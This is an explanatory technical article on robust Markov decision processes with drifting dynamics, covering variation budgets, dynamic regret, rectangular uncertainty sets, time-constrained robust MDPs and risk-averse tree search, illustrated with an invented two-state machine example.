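# Robust Markov decision processes with drifting dynamics and variation budgets

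## What does it mean for an environment to drift, and how is drift measured?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At each step, a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to its next state. The transition kernel, or "the dynamics", is the table of next-state probabilities for every state-action pair. The standard model assumes that this table never changes, but in practice it often does, as when parts wear out, traffic patterns shift or customers lose interest. An environment drifts when its transition probabilities or rewards change while the decision maker is acting in it.

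Researchers in robust planning and online learning have studied this problem largely separately. Robust planning aims to find a policy that performs well under the worst dynamics in some plausible range. Online learning aims to find an algorithm that learns unknown dynamics from experience while losing little reward. Both need some limit on how far the dynamics can move, because no method does well if the system can change arbitrarily at each step. Much of online learning uses a variation budget, which limits the total change over the whole run.

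### Planning when the dynamics are uncertain but fixed

The running example is an invented machine with two states, working and broken. Its figures are calculated from the definitions rather than taken from a paper. A working machine can run at full speed, which earns 1 per step but leaves it broken at the next step with probability $q$, or at low speed, which earns 0.8 per step and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing for one step while a mechanic repairs it, and then it works again. At the start, $q$ is 0.10.

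A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a general policy may use everything that has happened so far. The notation here follows Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $P$ for the transition kernel, $r$ for the reward and $s_t, a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$. The return of the policy is

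$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Bigr],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is this same expectation for a run that begins in that state. For the machine with $\gamma = 0.99$, starting from the working state, permanent full speed has a value of $1/((1-\gamma)(1+\gamma q))$. That is about 91 when $q$ is 0.10 and about 77 when $q$ is 0.30. Permanent low speed has a value of 80 in either case. The better choice switches from full to low speed when $q$ passes roughly 0.25.

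An operator who knows only that $q$ lies somewhere between 0.10 and 0.30 has a robust MDP to solve. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every kernel that the operator considers plausible, for instance all those within some margin of the frequencies in past data. The objective is

$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P),$$

that is, to find the policy whose worst return over the set is as high as possible. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the decision maker chooses a policy and an adversary called "nature" then chooses the kernel. For the machine, nature's worst choice is $q = 0.30$ and the robust answer is low speed, with 80 guaranteed.

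In this basic form nature chooses once, and the kernel then stays the same for ever. The uncertainty is about which table is the true one, and time does not enter into it. This matters more than it may seem to, as one of Grand-Clément's examples shows. There are two possible kernels. Under one of them the first action leads to a state that pays and the second to a state that pays nothing, and under the other the two actions trade places. The best stationary policy can only toss a coin at every visit. A decision maker with a memory tosses the coin once, looks at where it led, and picks the paying action every time after that. The deduction is sound only because nature has committed itself. If the kernel can change later, the evidence from the first transition goes out of date. (Whether an ordinary robust policy covers changing dynamics anyway depends largely on whether the uncertainty set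 is rectangular, meaning that nature can choose the worst case separately for each state or each state-action pair.)

### Three measures of drift

Drift is a change in $q$ itself, whereas a breakdown changes only the machine's state. The learning literature usually also assumes that drift comes from outside. In *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) let rewards and transition probabilities vary over time independently of the policy. One of their examples is a company that sells used cars at daily auctions. The state is its stock and the action is the number of cars it lists, but the dealers' bidding also shifts with demand that the company does not control. Wear that depends on how hard the operator drives the machine is not drift in this sense and belongs in the description of the state.

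Adding time to the state formally turns any drifting MDP into an ordinary one. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) points out that this helps little when there is only a single run, because the learner cannot explore along the time axis. It can return to a state to gather more data about it, but it cannot return to an earlier time.

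The usual approach is to limit the change, most simply by limiting the number of changes. A piecewise-stationary environment is constant except for at most $L$ abrupt changes at unknown times. The count ignores size, so a rise in $q$ from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as much as one from 0.10 to 0.90. It also handles gradual change badly, because every step adds to the count. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, make this point against earlier guarantees that depend on the count.

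A rate limit, also known as a Lipschitz bound in time, restricts the change in any single step. Lecarpentier and Rachelson use one for planning, requiring the next-state distributions at times $t$ and $t'$ to differ by at most $L_p|t - t'|$ for every state-action pair, and they place a similar limit on rewards. They measure the difference between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability moves between states and how far apart those states are. Most of the learning papers use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 2. Values measured with the two distances are not interchangeable. When $q$ goes from 0.10 to 0.30, the probability of breaking rises by 0.2 and the probability of continuing to work falls by 0.2, so the L1 change is 0.4. If the two states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein change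 is 0.2.

The variation budget limits the sum of the changes. In the form that Cheung and colleagues and Ortner and colleagues both use, the variation in the dynamics over $T$ steps is

$$B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \bigl\| p_{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - p_t(\cdot \mid s,a) \bigr\|_1 ,$$

and the variation in mean rewards is

$$B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \bigl| r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a) \bigr| .$$

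Total drift is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in the next-state distribution of any state-action pair.

The variation budget came to MDPs from simpler problems. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) introduced the term in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* for cost functions that change over time. They called the set of all sequences within the budget a "temporal uncertainty set" and noted that the approach resembles robust optimisation, at least in spirit. The MDP papers build on the version for bandits that Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) gave in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. This is in effect an MDP with one state, so there are no transitions to drift and the budget applies to the mean payouts. The budget was attractive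 because it allows many patterns of change. In one illustration, the same budget of 3 allows payouts that oscillate over the whole horizon, or faster oscillations that stop after the first third. Work on optimisation still uses such budgets. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) applies one to gradients for the same reason, because it covers both rare regime shifts and small changes in every period.

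The machine now runs for 10,000 steps. In the first two histories below, $q$ ends at 0.30, and in the third it hardly changes.

| History of $q$ | Number of changes | Largest L1 change in one step | Variation $B_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even rise from 0.10 to 0.30 | 9,999 | 0.00004 | 0.4 |
| One jump from 0.10 to 0.30 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alternation between 0.10 and 0.11 | 9,999 | 0.02 | about 200 |

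The variation budget is the same for the slow rise and the jump, unlike the other two measures. A rate limit loose enough to admit the jump would also allow a change of that size at every step, for a total of about 4,000. This is a strong reason to use the budget when the form of the drift isn't known in advance.

The machine in the third row, which flickers between 0.10 and 0.11, is nearly stationary for practical purposes. Full speed is always the best policy, and an operator who assumed a constant 0.105 would never be off by more than 0.005. Yet this machine's variation is about 500 times that of the machine that ends up failing three times as often. Variation measures the length of the path the dynamics travel, not how far they end up from the start or whether the best policy changes along the way. The size of the variation therefore doesn't show how serious the drift is.

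Because the sum counts only the largest change at each step, the total also depends on whether changes happen together. If 100 state-action pairs each shift by 0.4, the total is 0.4 when they all shift at the same step and 40 when each shifts at a different step. For optimisation problems, *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) proposes a family of measures that assign less variation to changes confined to a short period or to a small part of the domain. These would not obviously help with the flickering machine, whose changes go on all the time.

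Papers on episodic problems, in which the decision maker starts afresh every $H$ steps, measure variation differently, so a budget figure is hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares step $h$ of one episode with step $h$ of the next, and adds up these differences over all steps and episodes. Differences between consecutive steps within an episode do not count. Suppose that the 10,000 steps are 100 working days of 100 steps each, and that $q$ climbs from 0.10 in the morning to 0.30 in the evening every day. The episodic variation is zero, while the step-to-step formula gives about 80. The even rise over the whole run gives 0.4 by the step-to-step formula and about 40 by the episodic one, because the episodic sum counts each day's shift 100 times, once for every step of the day.

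The word "budget" can mean either a limit on variation assumed beforehand or the variation that actually occurred. *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020) makes no assumption about how the MDP changes and states its guarantees in terms of the total variation that actually occurs. Such a guarantee holds without an assumed limit, but it gives a number in advance only if someone assumes a value for the drift beforehand.

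### Regret, and what to compare a learner with

Online learning judges an algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses relative to some benchmark. Static regret takes as its benchmark the single policy that would have earned most over the whole run, chosen with hindsight. This comes from adversarial online learning, where nature may pick every reward at will and a more demanding benchmark would be out of reach. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a benchmark that uses the optimal policy for each moment's true dynamics. Cheung and colleagues write it as

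$$\text{DynReg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( \rho_t^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t,a_t)] \bigr),$$

where $\rho_t^*$ is the best long-run average reward that anyone could obtain if the rewards and dynamics of step $t$ stayed frozen for ever. Other papers vary the benchmark somewhat. Ortner and colleagues, for example, use the best policy that may depend on time, and Mao and colleagues the best policy for each episode.

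Under drift, the best fixed policy can be a poor benchmark. Besbes and colleagues give an example from optimisation in which the loss of an action $x$ is $x^2$ during the first half of the run and $x^2 - 2x$ during the second. The best action is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed action is $1/2$, which incurs $1/4$ more loss than necessary at every step. A learner that matched this fixed action would have zero static regret, yet over $T$ steps its total loss would exceed the minimum by $T/4$.

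The same is true of the machine. Suppose $q$ jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 halfway through 10,000 steps. Full speed earns an average of $1/(1+q)$ per step, which is about 0.909 before the jump and 0.769 after it, while low speed always earns 0.8. Running at full speed throughout earns about 8,392 and running at low speed throughout earns 8,000, so full speed is the best single policy. An operator who always runs at full speed therefore has a static regret of about zero, despite never reacting to the jump. The dynamic benchmark switches to low speed at the jump and earns about 8,545, so the same operator has a dynamic regret of about 154.

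A variation budget makes the harder benchmark attainable, but only if the budget is small enough. Besbes and colleagues prove that when the budget grows in proportion to $T$, every policy has worst-case regret that also grows in proportion to $T$. The flickering machine is easy to operate, yet it falls in this class because it uses 0.02 of the budget per step. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst sequence the budget permits, and a budget of 200 permits much harder sequences than a flicker. An operator who knew only that figure would get no useful assurance from it.

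Robust planning and online learning have different aims, even when they assume the same limit on drift. Robust planning seeks a minimum return, guaranteed before the run begins, for every kernel or sequence of kernels in the set. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner is given the current dynamics and guards against the worst way they could evolve under the rate limit. Online learning starts without the dynamics and aims to keep the total shortfall against a moving benchmark small. Success at one is no evidence of success at the other. Always running the machine at low speed earns 0.8 per step however $q$ changes, but in the example with the jump it has a dynamic regret of about 545, worse than never reacting. An operator who ran at full speed, noticed the jump a hundred steps late and then slowed down would have a dynamic regret of about 3. During those hundred steps, though, the machine would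 earn less than the cautious plan guarantees and would break down far more often than before. That is well worth accepting if a breakdown only loses a step. If a breakdown can injure someone, low regret is little reassurance, because regret adds up losses over the whole run and can stay small despite a bad period.

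## Does an ordinary robust policy already cover changing dynamics?

An ordinary robust policy guarantees a return against every fixed kernel in the uncertainty set. If the policy is stationary, the set is rectangular, and rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon, the same guarantee holds when the kernel drifts within the set, even if nature can pick a new one at every step. The exact conditions depend on how much nature observes before it chooses.

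This is a result in robust planning, where the set is given in advance and nobody learns the dynamics during planning or execution. It goes back to Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), which was concerned not with drift but with estimation errors, to which the best policy can be very sensitive. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, their shorter companion paper, explains that nature can be static, choosing the transition probabilities once, or time-varying, changing them at will within the set. A sound set is much easier to estimate for a static nature, but the planning problem then seems hard to solve. Planning against a time-varying nature is easy, but it is difficult to define a statistically meaningful set.

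They estimated the uncertainty set as though the dynamics were fixed, then planned for the worst case in which the dynamics could change over time, which can only make the plan more cautious. They proved that the static and time-varying problems have the same value in the discounted problem with an infinite horizon, so allowing for change does not lower the value there. With a finite horizon the two values can differ, but the gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows, at a rate set by the discount factor. A deadline matters because the most harmful transition out of a state can depend on how much time is left. Without a deadline, the future is the same at every visit to a state, so the most harmful transition is the same too.

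### Rectangular sets

A set is rectangular by state-action pair, or sa-rectangular, if nature can choose the next-state distribution for each pair independently of its choices for the others. It is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, if nature can choose independently for each state, though the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) attaches a set of distributions to each state-action pair and proves that under rectangularity all the main results of dynamic programming have robust counterparts.

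The central one is the robust Bellman equation. Write $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for the distributions that the set allows for action $a$ in state $s$. For an sa-rectangular set, the best guaranteed value of each state satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\bigr].$$

The decision maker picks the best action assuming that nature will then pick the worst distribution for that step, and values the future in the same way. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the solution.

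In the machine example only $q$ is uncertain, so the set is sa-rectangular. With $q$ between 0.10 and 0.30 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the solution is 80 for the working state and 79.2 for the broken one. Low speed gives $0.8 + 0.99 \times 80 = 80$. A single step at full speed, with $q$ at its worst value of 0.30, gives about 79.96, so low speed is still better. This calculation doesn't require $q$ to stay the same from one step to the next.

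A variant of the example, also invented, shows the difference between the two kinds of rectangularity. The machine now has two full-speed settings, A and B, whose breakage probabilities each lie between 0.10 and 0.30 and always add up to 0.40. The set is s-rectangular because only one state is involved, but it isn't sa-rectangular because the two probabilities cannot both be high at once. An operator who tosses a fair coin between A and B at every step faces an average breakage probability of 0.20 whatever nature does. By calculation, this policy guarantees a value of about 83.5, which is better than running at low speed.

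### What nature sees before it chooses

Whether that 83.5 still holds when the dynamics change depends on the order of moves. Grand-Clément distinguishes three models of a time-varying nature, which knows the full past in each. In Model 1, nature chooses the next-state distribution after seeing the current state and action. In Model 2, it sees the current state but chooses before the action. In Model 3, it must choose a whole kernel before it sees the current state.

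If nature chooses after seeing the state and the action, constraints that link the kernel's distributions at different state-action pairs do not restrict it. It needs only one distribution from the set at each step, and it can take the next one from a different kernel. Model 1 therefore depends on $\mathcal{P}$ only through the sa-rectangular extension $\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})$, the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. Model 2 likewise depends only on the s-rectangular extension $\mathrm{Rec}_{s}(\mathcal{P})$.

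Theorem 4.5 in Grand-Clément's notes covers Model 1. Let $\kappa$ stand for nature's rule for choosing distributions from the history, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be compact (closed and bounded). Then

$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{\kappa}\ R(\pi,\kappa) \;=\; \max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}\ \ \min_{P \in \mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})} R(\pi,P).$$

The left side lets both players use the whole history, and the right side is an ordinary robust problem with a fixed kernel. Some stationary policy is optimal on both sides from every starting state. Against any stationary policy, nature can do the most damage by choosing one kernel in the extension and keeping it.

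This last point holds because, once the decision maker has fixed a stationary policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP. In this MDP, the states are the state-action pairs, the actions are the distributions in the set, and the objective is to minimize the return. An ordinary MDP always has a stationary optimal policy, and a stationary policy for nature is a fixed kernel.

Theorem 4.6 gives the corresponding result for Model 2. A stationary policy is again optimal, and the worst case for any stationary policy is again a fixed kernel, now taken from the s-rectangular extension. But the theorem equates the time-varying problem only with finding the best *stationary* policy against a fixed kernel. Concluding that this policy is also the best of all policies against a fixed kernel requires the s-rectangular extension to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, a condition that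 Theorem 4.5 does not need.

For the machine with two settings, the coin toss keeps its guarantee of 83.5 in Model 2. In Model 1, nature can see how the coin lands and then make the machine break with probability 0.30 at the chosen setting. The coin toss then guarantees only about 77, and low speed gives the best guarantee, 80. So an ordinary robust policy may fall short of its guarantee against a nature that reacts to each action, unless the planner used an sa-rectangular set. The learning literature usually assumes external drift, which cannot react in this way. Such drift is a weaker opponent than nature in Model 2, so the coin toss keeps its guarantee against it.

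### Why learning from history has no value

The convexity condition matters because a decision maker can learn from experience. In the two-kernel example, a decision maker with memory can use the first visit to identify which action earns the reward. With a reward of 1 for each success and $\gamma = 0.99$, by Grand-Clément's formulas, the policy that learns guarantees a return of about 49.3 against a fixed kernel, compared with about 24.9 for tossing a coin at every visit.

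Under Model 2, nature chooses again at each visit, and nothing that happened on earlier visits limits its options. If the decision maker takes the first action with probability $x$, nature can reduce the chance of payment to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which is at most one half. The best guaranteed return is therefore 24.9, which the coin toss achieves. The policy that learned is guaranteed only about 0.5, because its action is predictable after the first visit and nature can swap the kernels so that it is never paid again.

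Here the ordinary robust policy, the best one against a fixed kernel, fails almost completely once the kernel can change. This happens even though the set is s-rectangular, because it is not convex. If the set also contained the mixtures of the two kernels, nature could permanently choose the even mixture, under which both actions yield a reward half the time. There would be nothing to learn, every policy would earn 24.9, and a fixed kernel would be as harmful as a changing one.

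### When the set is not rectangular

Without rectangularity, the equivalence can fail even when only one policy is available. Grand-Clément's example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and a single action. The process starts in $s_0$ and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state and 0 whenever it moves. One kernel sends both states to $s_0$, another sends both to $s_1$, and the uncertainty set consists of these two kernels and all their mixtures. The set is convex, but it is not s-rectangular because each kernel in it gives the next state the same distribution from $s_0$ as from $s_1$.

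A fixed kernel in this set leads to $s_0$ with some probability $\lambda$ and to $s_1$ otherwise. After the first step, the probability of staying in the same state is $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which is at least one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lowest return under any fixed kernel is about 50. A time-varying nature can reduce the return to 0 by alternating between the kernel that leads to $s_1$ and the one that leads to $s_0$, starting with $s_1$, so that the process changes state at every step and never earns a reward.

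This alternation follows a fixed timetable regardless of what the decision maker does, so a regular external cycle could produce it by accident. A planner who assumed a fixed kernel would guarantee a return of 50 and might get 0. The s-rectangular extension contains a fixed kernel that always swaps the two states and has a return of 0, so a planner who used the extension would have seen this risk. Replacing a set by its rectangular extension is a safe way to prepare for changing dynamics, but it can be very pessimistic if the dynamics don't change. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, also treat rectangularity as decisive for how static and game formulations of robust planning are connected.

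If nature must choose before it sees the state and the uncertainty set is not s-rectangular, a stationary policy may no longer be optimal either. Grand-Clément constructs a four-state problem in which the best stationary policy guarantees 3/10, while a policy that changes its randomisation after the first step guarantees 5/16. Nature must then act on a belief about the current state, a problem with an established theory. Planning against a fixed nature isn't necessarily easier, since even computing the worst fixed kernel for a given policy can be NP-hard when the set is not rectangular.

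Rectangularity is sufficient but not necessary for a single worst case to hold in all states at once. *Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Adjé and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a weaker containment condition. For any values assigned to the future, the set must contain one member that is worst for every state and one that is best for every state. In the paper's example, one parameter affects two states, so the set is not rectangular, but the condition still holds for any policy that avoids the action through which the parameter affects the second state.

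### What the guarantee costs and where it ends

Li and colleagues also studied how the values behave when the kernel keeps changing. If a planner updates the values with a different kernel each time, the values may not converge to a single answer, but they do converge to a fixed set, and Li and colleagues give an algorithm that computes bounds on that set. Their test case is a simulated balloon crossing a grid of 81 cells from one corner to the opposite one. At each step the balloon can thrust in one of eight directions or not at all, and it incurs a cost equal to its distance from the target plus fuel. In calm cells it reaches the intended cell or one of the two beside it, and in gusty cells it moves to a random neighbour. The dynamics change only in the "unreliable" cells, where either the air is still and the balloon goes where it steers, or a front carries it up or diagonally up to the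 right regardless of its thrust.

The discounted costs, for which lower is better, were bounded as follows.

| Policy | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the most favourable wind | 62.25 | 101.58 |
| Planned for the worst wind (robust) | 70.52 | 70.63 |
| Re-optimised for the actual wind | 62.25 | 70.61 |

By these bounds, the robust policy's expected cost is at most about 8 above the best that any policy could achieve, while the optimistic policy could do about 31 worse than the robust one. (Two figure captions give expected costs of 54.2 and 96.7 for the optimistic and robust cases, which do not match the table.) The authors then drew the wind at random at each of 50 time steps and averaged over 50 trials. The cost of the optimistic policy varied most, and that of the robust policy varied by less than 0.1. The re-optimised policy did best, with an average cost below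 70. However, its recursion also uses the winds of all the remaining steps, which a pilot could not know, so it is better read as a benchmark with perfect foresight. Random winds are also milder than the adversary in the theorems, and the authors built this wind field for the demonstration. The study shows that robustness to change can add little to the expected cost, but gives no reason to expect that it usually does.

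The robust policy gives up more reward in the machine example, where the operator runs at low speed throughout and gets 80 instead of the 91 that full speed would have earned if $q$ had stayed at 0.10. The policy must allow for $q$ jumping from one end of the interval to the other at every step, so it is just as cautious when $q$ rises slowly. Even a long record with few breakdowns can't justify speeding up, because $q$ could jump to 0.30 at the next step. Limiting the adversary's drift would allow a less cautious plan, but the adversary's options would then depend on the current kernel, so these theorems don't apply directly.

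The guarantee also holds only while the dynamics stay inside the uncertainty set. Suppose the operator has seen 100 breakdowns in 1,000 steps at full speed and, treating $q$ as constant, adopts a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.12. The robust policy is then full speed, with a guaranteed value of about 89. If $q$ later rises to 0.30 and stays there, full speed is worth only 77 from that point on, which is less than the guarantee and less than low speed would earn. Collecting more data before the rise would not have helped, because it would have narrowed the interval and $q$ would have left it sooner.

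## How can a worst-case plan use a limit on drift?

To benefit from a limit on drift, a worst-case planner must track the current dynamics and, if the limit is on total drift, how much drift has already occurred. The methods in this section are robust planning methods, which assume the limit from the start, except for a search method at the end that also learns.

A simpler version of the machine shows how much a limit on drift can help. This machine always runs at full speed and earns 1 for each step it begins in working order, and a breakdown ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected return is $1/(1 - 0.95 \times 0.9)$, or about 6.90, if $q$ stays at 0.10. If nature can pick any $q$ between 0.10 and 0.30 at every step, it picks 0.30 throughout, and the expected return is about 2.99.

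Suppose that $q$ starts at 0.10 and can rise by at most 0.02 before each step, including the first, until it reaches 0.30. In the worst case it is 0.12 at the first step, 0.14 at the second and 0.30 from the tenth onwards. The machine is worth 2.99 at the tenth step, so it is worth $1 + 0.95 \times 0.72 \times 2.99$, or about 3.04, at the ninth. Working back to the first step gives about 4.59. The rate limit therefore recovers a little over 40% of the difference between the two extremes.

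### Limiting the change in each step

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of limit into a general model. It describes the dynamics by a short vector of parameters $\psi$, such as the mass and length of a pendulum. An ordinary robust planner lets nature choose a new mass and length at every step. In a time-constrained robust MDP, the parameters can move by at most $L$ per step, so $\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$, as when a rod gradually wears down or stretches.

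Nature's options now depend on the previous parameters, so the state alone no longer determines the value. Zouitine and colleagues therefore plan over pairs $(s, \psi)$. Nature's move is a change $b$ of size at most $L$, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s,\psi) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\|b\| \le L}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{\psi+b}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\, v(s', \psi + b) \Bigr],$$

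where $\pi$ is the distribution over actions that the decision maker uses at $(s,\psi)$. (In this equation nature knows the probabilities of the actions. In the training algorithm it also sees the action itself, which makes it a stronger opponent.)

The main theorem shows that the right-hand side is a contraction. Applying it to two guesses at the value function reduces the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its original size. This holds because $p_{\psi+b}$ is still a probability distribution, so averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and neither can taking a maximum or a minimum. Repeated application therefore converges to a unique solution from any starting guess. The proof doesn't require a rectangular set, which is useful because the mass of a pendulum affects every state-action pair at once.

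In the machine example $\psi$ is just $q$, and the value of 4.59 applies when the operator knows that $q$ starts at 0.10. If the operator knows only that $q$ starts somewhere between 0.10 and 0.30, the worst case is that it starts at 0.30 and stays there. A constant $q$ obeys every rate limit, so the value is 2.99 again. The limit helps in this example only because the operator knows the current dynamics.

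Seeing the parameters also lets the operator respond to them. Suppose the operator can sell the working machine for 4 at any time, ending the run. Under an ordinary robust plan, the operator sells at once, because running the machine for one more step with $q$ at 0.30 and then selling it is worth only 3.66. Under the rate limit, the best plan is to run the machine until $q$ reaches 0.20 and then sell, which guarantees about 4.78. An operator who can't see $q$ could get the same guarantee by always selling after five steps. But if $q$ never rises, the operator who can see it keeps the machine running and earns 6.90 on average, compared with about 5.57 for the one who sells after five steps.

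### When the planner cannot see the parameters

Oracle-TC is the version of the method that observes $\psi$. Zouitine and colleagues propose two other versions for when $\psi$ is hidden. Stacked-TC gives the policy the previous state and action as well as the current state, since the latest transition contains some evidence about the parameters. Vanilla TC uses only the current state. During training the adversary still obeys the rate limit, but the decision maker faces a partially observable game, in which an optimal policy that depends only on the current state may not exist and repeatedly applying the Bellman equation may not converge.

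What remains is a bound on how quickly a policy's robust return can change. For rewards between 0 and 1, it changes per step by at most

$$L' = \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, L_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, L_r ,$$

where $L_P$ limits the L1 change in the transition probabilities and $L_r$ the change in rewards. This is a weak guarantee. In the machine example $L_P$ is 0.04, and the bound allows a change of 15.2 per step when no policy can ever earn more than 20. A rise in $q$ from 0.10 to 0.12 actually lowers the long-run value by only about 0.8.

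The experiments were more encouraging. In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues tested the three versions on five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with three uncertain physical parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. They added the time constraint to two existing methods, RARL and M2TD3, which both train a policy against an adversary. For comparison, they used TD3, a standard non-robust learning method, and domain randomisation, which trains on randomly drawn parameters. They trained each method for five million steps with ten random seeds.

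For the main test, they trained a new adversary against each finished policy and let it move the parameters by at most 0.001 per step, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They also tested the policies on a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter settings. The scores below are averages over the five robots, scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The three TC rows are the versions built on M2TD3.

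| Method | Worst case under drift | Worst fixed setting | Average over fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-TC | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Stacked-TC | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Vanilla TC | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 that sees the parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hiding the parameters reduced performance only slightly here. Vanilla TC nearly matched Oracle-TC under drift, and it did better than Stacked-TC, which had more information. The gain came from the time constraint rather than from seeing the parameters, since M2TD3 scored only 1.39 even when it could see them. Oracle-TC's strong performance under drift came with a poor result in the worst fixed setting.

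The size of the gain is less certain than the averages suggest. Oracle-TC scored 7.79 on the Hopper robot and between 1.49 and 2.76 on the other four. Each score is divided by the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, so a robot with a small gap can dominate the average. The benefit also depended on the underlying method. The vanilla version built on RARL scored 1.46, about the same as domain randomisation. The "worst case" is also an estimate, because it came from a trained adversary, and a better adversary might lower it. Zouitine and colleagues did check that the adversaries' training had levelled off.

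### Searching ahead from the current model

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS) uses the same kind of limit differently. At every step, the planner receives an accurate model of the current dynamics, called a snapshot. It plans a few steps ahead, assuming the worst evolution that the rate limit allows. It then takes one action and replans with the next snapshot.

The search builds a tree of possible futures. At each decision point it takes the action with the highest value, and at each chance event it assumes the worst transition probabilities and rewards within the limit. Finding an exact solution is a hard combinatorial problem because each model constrains the next. RATS ignores this constraint and requires only that the model $k$ steps ahead lie within $k L_p$ of the current snapshot. It treats rewards in the same way. Two successive models can then lie on opposite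 sides of the snapshot, up to $(2k+1)L_p$ apart, although the true limit is $L_p$. This relaxation makes the search much easier but the plan more cautious than necessary.

The shortcut loses no accuracy in the machine example because the worst sequence moves steadily in one direction. The value is about 4.93 rather than 4.59 only because the snapshot fixes $q$ at 0.10 for the first step.

RATS looks for the worst distribution at a chance event by starting from the current one and shifting probability to the worst next state, taking it from the others in proportion to their current probabilities, until it reaches the limit. This doesn't always give the exact minimum, although Lecarpentier and Rachelson say it does. For example, suppose three possible next states are each one unit apart and have values of 10, 1 and 0. The current distribution gives the first two a probability of one half each,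 and the limit is a Wasserstein distance of 0.5. The RATS formula takes a quarter from each, which gives an expected value of 2.75. Taking the whole half from the state worth 10 uses the same distance and gives 0.5. The formula is exact when there are only two possible next states, as with the machine. With more than two, it can make the plan less cautious than the stated guarantee requires.

The search also takes a lot of computation, which grows in proportion to $(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^{d}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $d$ is the depth of the tree. The planner relies on an estimate of the value beyond that depth, and an error of $\delta$ in this estimate can change the value at the root by up to $\gamma^{d}\delta$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, the planner therefore needs either a deep tree or a good estimate.

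Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS in 2019 on a small grid with a goal at each end of a bridge and holes along the sides. Reaching a goal gave a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gave a reward of -1. The goal on the right was closer, but either side of the bridge could become slippery over time, with the chance of slipping each way rising to 0.45. One baseline planned at each step as if the current snapshot would last, and the other planned with the true future dynamics.

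The snapshot planner always went right first, so it did well when the left side became slippery and badly when the right side did. RATS always went left first, which gave up some reward in the favourable case but made its average return vary less. RATS also had the highest average return over the worst 5% of runs. It beat even the planner that had access to the future dynamics, which maximised the overall average. The experiment shows the intended behaviour, but in a setting designed to produce it. The assumed limit on drift was also very loose. With $L_p = 1$, and if neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the planner must allow for all the probability to shift by a whole cell in one step.

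### Limiting the number of deviations

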